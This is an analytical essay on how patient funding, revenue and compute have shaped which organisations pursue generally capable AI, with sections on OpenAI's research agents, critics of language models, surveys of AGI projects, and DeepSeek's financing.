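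Automated research gives these companies a long-term project with early income, because they can sell each improved agent while they work towards the full system. It could also make research less cautious, since researchers could try an unfashionable experiment without spending a month writing code for it. OpenAI's researchers value the agents. When they were asked in separate questions how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff.

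People still choose the direction of research, though. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. The staff who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

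Cheaper labour also makes compute relatively scarcer. OpenAI expects compute to become a bigger constraint as agents remove other obstacles, so the competition for chips, which Tworek lost, may get harder. Labs can also redirect spare compute quickly, as OpenAI did in August after it restricted experiments on Astra-class models because they might have critical hacking abilities. Compute for such experiments fell by 59% in the following week, and work on other classes of model took up about 85% of the freed compute.

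### Whether language models crowd out other routes

In June 2024 François Chollet, a software engineer who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the company for ending the open publication of frontier research and for starting a rush of money into language models that left little room for anything else.

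Yann LeCun made similar arguments while at Meta. In February 2023 he called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI. In May 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on them, because large companies dominated that field. In late 2025, as he prepared to leave Meta, he complained that language models took up nearly all the available resources.

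Richard Sutton's argument in a September 2025 interview with Patel was more about learning than money. He thinks a language model imitates human writing and has no goals of its own, so it gets no correction from the world. He also thinks researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become attached to it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake their methods.

Defenders answer that scaling up language models is the route to AGI, so concentrating on it is efficient. Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that deep learning worked and got predictably better with scale. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "new class of intelligence" and, in many ways, a beginning. The Decoder, which reported his remarks, noted that a growing number of researchers considered the approach a dead end.

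Results since then have favoured the defenders. In December 2024, six months after Chollet's interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on his test within the spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Earlier language models had scored almost nothing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had been stuck on it for about ninety years, so there was no written solution for a model to imitate.

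The critics can fairly reply that these systems are no longer the ones they were criticising. OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, to reason at length before answering. Chollet can also object to the higher score. As Fletcher and Khan explain, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and thinks developers can get a good performance by using enough data. But a language-model company paid to combine the two approaches, and its revenue made that much easier. Nobody can know how far AI would have got without ChatGPT, but a setback of five years or more now looks very unlikely. Chollet's complaint about secrecy has held up better, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a recent example of such secrecy.

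Alternatives to language models have more money than ever, but a very small share of total AI funding. Neolabs have raised billions of dollars to pursue them, and LeCun's own company raised $1.03 billion within months of his complaint. He could hardly have raised a tenth of that for the same idea in 2015. Much of the money came because investors had seen from ChatGPT what a successful general system could earn. But Anthropic spends roughly $1.03 billion a month on compute for training, research and internal use.

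Small labs also have to buy chips in the same market as the large ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the labs of Google and Meta roughly another 15%. More than half was elsewhere, so a small lab with money could rent some, but it would be bidding against companies whose customers pay several dollars for each dollar of serving cost. Todd thinks compute prices may be rising (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

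Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases in which incentives or luck, rather than merit, decide what a field pursues. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, because it makes earnings the measure of scientific success. They also doubt that rival benchmarks such as Chollet's can correct this, because researchers chase the highest score on those too. Their argument is strongest where a weakness in a model doesn't yet lose the company customers. It is weaker for language models as a whole, which have earned researchers' attention through results as well as revenue.

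Continual learning is the clearest case to watch. Sutton's Oak Lab is working on it. Tworek wanted to pursue it at OpenAI, using the company's chips and engineers. The results so far support Pachocki's faith in language models, but according to people close to Tworek, OpenAI never gave his project enough compute for a fair test.

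## Does payback explain who pursued generally capable AI?

The labs changed their research once customers were paying for it, as we would expect from the financial explanation. If that explanation is right, few organisations should have tried to build generally capable AI before there were customers for it, and those that did should have had a funder who could wait for a return or who wanted something other than money. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, twice tried to list every organisation working on generally capable AI, and their lists are the best available test of both predictions.

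### Counting the projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, most of them in universities or companies. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with more sources, including Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. The team read papers, websites and press articles, and counted a project as active if its staff had published any update in the previous three years. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

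They also found projects that Baum had missed, raising his 2017 total from 45 to 70. Fifty-seven of those 70 were still active in 2020, and the field had hardly grown. The table counts some projects twice because two kinds of institution shared them.

| Home of the project | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
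| Listed company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government body | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Universities seemed to lead in 2017 only because the first search had missed most of the small companies. They did lose six projects over the next three years, mainly because the professors in charge retired or moved to other work.

The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Each had the kind of payer the financial explanation predicts. Google covered DeepMind's losses, and OpenAI had donors and then investors who had accepted a cap on their returns. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project used public money to try to simulate brains on computers. Both were based in Lausanne and started by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Even here, the European Commission hoped for an economic return on its funding, because it thought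 a simulated brain might help revive Europe's economy. Both projects have since ended without producing a generally capable system.

Nine of the 72 projects had military connections. Most were university projects, such as ACT-R and Soar, with grants for basic research from DARPA or the US Navy. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, though a secret programme wouldn't appear in a survey of public documents.

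### Private projects without payback

Most of the 39 private companies, which make up more than half of the list, were tiny. Their size helps reconcile them with the financial explanation, even though almost none of them could have named a date for payback. The smallest size class in the survey was five full-time people or fewer, and the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. At the $130,000 a person that Ben Goertzel budgeted in 2010, a team of five costs $650,000 a year. A founder can often find that much from savings, consulting work or a rich friend, so a small company can work on AGI without patient capital if its founder is willing to wait.

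A company is also easy to register and to list on Crunchbase, which supplied 14 of the 29 private companies new to the 2020 survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out a large number of projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other sign of doing so. Some of the projects they kept may not have done much more than make that claim.

Baum had earlier suggested that long-term research on AGI could bring in money in the short term, as language models later did. He called this profit-R&D synergy. The rise from 32 to 39 private companies might have been an early sign of it, but interest in every kind of AI was growing at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations.

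The claim that few would try therefore holds for people and money, but not for the number of organisations. If the 72 projects had an average of 30 full-time staff, which is probably an overestimate, they would have employed about 2,200 people. Voss and Jovanović put the number of AI researchers in the tens of thousands.

The survey's biggest weakness is its treatment of deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that did only deep learning unless they said they wanted to build AGI, because there were too many to check one by one. That was reasonable in 2020, but it left out Google Brain, which had produced the transformer. Someone using the list to predict where general AI would come from would have found OpenAI and DeepMind but missed the lab whose method both came to depend on. The researchers also searched mainly in English and saw only what projects chose to publish, so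 they call their count of 72 projects a minimum.

The claim about payers is harder to test because it is nearly true by definition, since any project that earns nothing needs somebody who tolerates that. A more informative test is how many payers who could wait chose general AI, and very few did. Governments, foundations and rich companies could all have afforded a lab like DeepMind in 2012, but almost none of them funded one. Patience may have been necessary for a large project, but it did not predict well who would start one.

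### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a useful check because it developed outside Silicon Valley and its circle of investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 graphics processors. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it spent another 1 billion yuan (about $155 million) on one with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang founded DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023.

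Liang explained the funding in an interview with 于 (2023), published in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He had talked to venture investors, but they needed an exit and wanted products quickly, so High-Flyer would pay. Basic research had a very low return, he said, and "if we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't". He compared buying the chips to a family buying a piano when it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

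This is almost exactly what the financial explanation predicts, but there is a less flattering account of High-Flyer's motives. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had suffered losses after Chinese regulators cracked down on computer-driven trading, and that it turned to AGI as the government was promoting advanced AI. The chips are some evidence against that account, because High-Flyer bought them two years before it announced the change, though it could also have used them for trading. Liang says that trading alone would have needed only a few, but he is not a neutral source.

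In 2024 Liang was still refusing outside money. He said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that the problem had never been money but American bans on exporting advanced chips. Two years later he changed his mind. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) gives the loss of staff as the main reason. Ten of the nearly 300 people credited on DeepSeek's V4 model report had left by the time it came out in April 2026, and two of the company's best-known researchers had gone to Tencent and ByteDance. Those who stayed held share options, but nobody could say what the options were worth, because no outsider had ever bought a share. A funding round would set a price, and DeepSeek created a new pool of options along with it, worth about 17.5 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) at that price.

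The terms were unusually good for the founder. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, Liang put in about $3 billion. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages and can't sell for five years. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan (more than $15 billion) and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan (about $91 billion), according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Most outside investors still have no vote.

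DeepSeek's sales are far too small to explain that valuation. It took in 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Anthropic took in that much about every nine hours in the September quarter. DeepSeek's run rate reached $1 billion in September, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. But that is more than eight times its average pace over the first seven months, and a recent price rise had helped.

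Liang told investors in May that he was in no hurry. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) summarises a meeting transcript that DeepSeek investors had confirmed. Liang called restraint the company's core strategy, described its consumer and business products as by-products of work on AGI, and said full commercialisation was probably very far off. DeepSeek set its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months. Liang thought the company could double its prices without losing much business, but chose not to.

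In August DeepSeek raised its prices to business customers by 2.3 to 4.5 times, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek營收翻倍 破10億美元 加速推進二輪融資*. Liang may have become more interested in revenue once he had investors, some of whom had pressed for more ways to charge. Or he may have been passing on costs, since Huawei was charging more for the chips DeepSeek wanted. But in September he told investors that increasing revenue wasn't a priority. DeepSeek's chatbot is still free and has no ads, and the company uses more than 70% of its compute to train new models. That share is weaker evidence of Liang's priorities than it seems, because Anthropic has far more customers and its share for training, research and internal use isn't much lower.

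The arrangement with High-Flyer seems to have ended because Liang needed more money, not because of impatience. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan (about $106 million) in the first seven months of 2026, and at that rate the first round alone would have covered its losses for about forty years. Liang answered to nobody and could wait as long as he liked for a return, but rivals had made researchers more expensive and he wanted much more compute. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, although Huawei could supply only about 16,000 at first.

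DeepSeek's staff may benefit most from Liang's patience. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the same meeting, reports that researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves, as long as compute is available. Liang named Bell Labs as an inspiration. But DeepSeek also hopes to list in Shanghai in early 2027, less than four years after it began, and nobody knows whether its researchers will keep that freedom once the company has public shareholders.

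### Other explanations

Some payers may simply have believed that AGI was near. A payer who expects it in eight years doesn't need to be patient, and Liang, who said in 2024 that it might take "two, five, or ten years", could be one of these believers. Most people with money thought AGI was centuries away or impossible, which helps explain why so few patient payers took part. But some believers, such as Goertzel, couldn't raise the money. Belief probably determined who wanted to build AGI, but only those with access to money could do it on a large scale.

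The need for compute explains a good deal about who has pursued generally capable AI since 2017. OpenAI turned to investors and DeepMind to Google because they needed compute, and by 2025 companies were making nearly all notable models. Liang told investors that compute was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The need for compute explains much less about earlier years, when university groups could still compete and most companies with enormous data centres didn't use them for general AI. Compute also depends partly on payback. Liang told 于 that Chinese cloud companies built computers suitable for large-scale training only in 2022, when customers working on self-driving cars were ready to pay for them.

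A few people recur across these projects. Markram started two of the four largest projects in the 2020 survey, Goertzel led two of the smaller ones, and Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical AIXI model, was on leave at DeepMind. If very few people know how to build such systems, projects will appear wherever those people go. DeepSeek's early record suggests the group is easier to enlarge than this implies. Liang said the team behind its V2 model was entirely home-grown and mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. According to a transcript published by The Low Down, he told investors that talent shortages usually end in two or three years, as people train. He was trying to raise money to keep his own staff at the time, so the shortage hadn't ended for DeepSeek.

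Rivalry between founders led to several of the frontier labs. Sam Altman proposed the lab that became OpenAI to Elon Musk in 2015 partly so that Google wouldn't reach AGI first. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with Altman. Rivalry creates more labs and makes them hurry, but the labs still need funding, and rivalry had nothing to do with Cyc or Soar. The 2020 survey also found more cooperation than talk of a race suggests. DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on safety research, and American groups took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner.

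National policy is the most obvious rival explanation for DeepSeek, but the company had already made its name when the state invested. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Hannas and colleagues note that a national laboratory led by Baidu said the same year that it would build a research platform for general AI. But only three of the 72 projects in 2020 were based in government bodies, two of them Chinese. A government-backed AI fund once planned to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but in the end contributed about $150 million. State-owned investors supplied more than a fifth of the second round. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, which ChinaTalk advises readers not to take literally. American policy may have affected the company more, since export controls force it to buy chips from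 Huawei.

Payback explains fairly well why most large funders stayed away from general AI before about 2020, and why those who paid for it had other income or other aims. It doesn't explain why Google and Liang funded it when hundreds of others just as rich didn't. Their beliefs about when general AI would arrive are probably a better explanation than access to compute or talent, which increasingly went where money had already gone.

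### The payers side by side

The payers differ at least as much in what ends their patience as in how long they can wait.

| Payer | How long it can wait | How much it can spend | What ends its patience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable company | About ten years at Google and Meta, nearly sixty at AT&T | Up to $185 billion a year on data centres and equipment | A threat to its main business, or a change of mind at the top | Google and DeepMind |
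| Founder with another business | As long as the founder likes | Hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely a few billion | Rivals that raise the price of staff and chips | High-Flyer and DeepSeek |
| Venture fund | Up to ten years, or until it can sell | Millions of dollars for a first bet, hundreds of millions in a popular lab | The date on which the fund closes | Peter Thiel and DeepMind |
| Government | Decades, but one budget at a time | About $1 billion over ten years for Strategic Computing | A programme that officials can no longer defend | DARPA and speech recognition |
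| University | A professor's career, but about five years for a student | Usually a handful of graphics processors | Failed grant applications and students who need jobs | Carnegie Mellon and ACT-R |
| Private patron or charity | Decades | Usually millions of dollars a year | A new interest, or a fortune that runs out | CIFAR and neural networks |
| Customers | Hardly at all | Tens of billions of dollars a year | A better or cheaper product | Anthropic |

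Apart from the largest companies, customers now supply the most money to the frontier labs, and they are the least patient payers. A lab can spend this money on long-term research only if its managers choose to, and the managers must make that choice again each time a rival releases a better model.

### Where long projects are likely to go

If revenue keeps growing, most of the money for long-horizon research will probably stay in the frontier labs, which will favour projects that also improve the current product, such as automated research. Researchers who want to move away from language models will have to go elsewhere, but they should find funding more easily than ever, because investors will have more gains to reinvest and former employees will have shares to sell. More labs may be like DeepSeek, with a rich founder who keeps voting control. Professors will mostly study models that companies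 have finished, unless governments buy them far more compute than they have bought so far.

A sharp fall in investment would hurt the labs with the largest bills first. OpenAI still depends on investors and Anthropic is tied to its compute contracts, so both would turn to whatever sells fastest. Google could keep funding its work from its profits. Neolabs that already have their money could do surprisingly well because, with small staffs and no customers, they can cut spending quickly. Those whose investors pay in stages might never receive the later payments. DeepSeek's investors can't withdraw, and Liang could postpone his data centre and return DeepSeek to something like the company it was in 2024.

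A crash in AI investment would help universities in one way, by making researchers easier to hire and chips cheaper to rent. Public funding would be less reliable. If investment fell because interest rates rose or data centres were too expensive, governments might well keep funding research. If it fell because AI had disappointed people, governments would probably cut their funding too, and confidence could take years to return, as it did in Britain after Lighthill's report. Unfashionable work would then depend on a few patrons who don't all lose interest at once, as research on neural networks once did.

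The third possibility is that a different approach overtakes language models. It would most likely come from a neolab, a university or a patron's lab, since the frontier labs have the strongest reasons to keep improving what they sell. But the payers are backing different approaches. ChinaTalk reports that Liang considers models of the physical world irrelevant to general intelligence, whereas Yann LeCun has built a company around them. Liang wants to solve learning, as Richard Sutton does at Oak Lab, and admits that his team doesn't yet know how.

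Who profits from a new approach would depend on how much compute it needs. If it needs as much as language models do, the frontier labs could copy it within months, as OpenAI copied Google's transformer, and its inventors would probably have to sell or join them. If it needs very little, as Sutton hopes, a small lab could bring it to market alone, and the largest companies would be paying for data centres they had much less use for.
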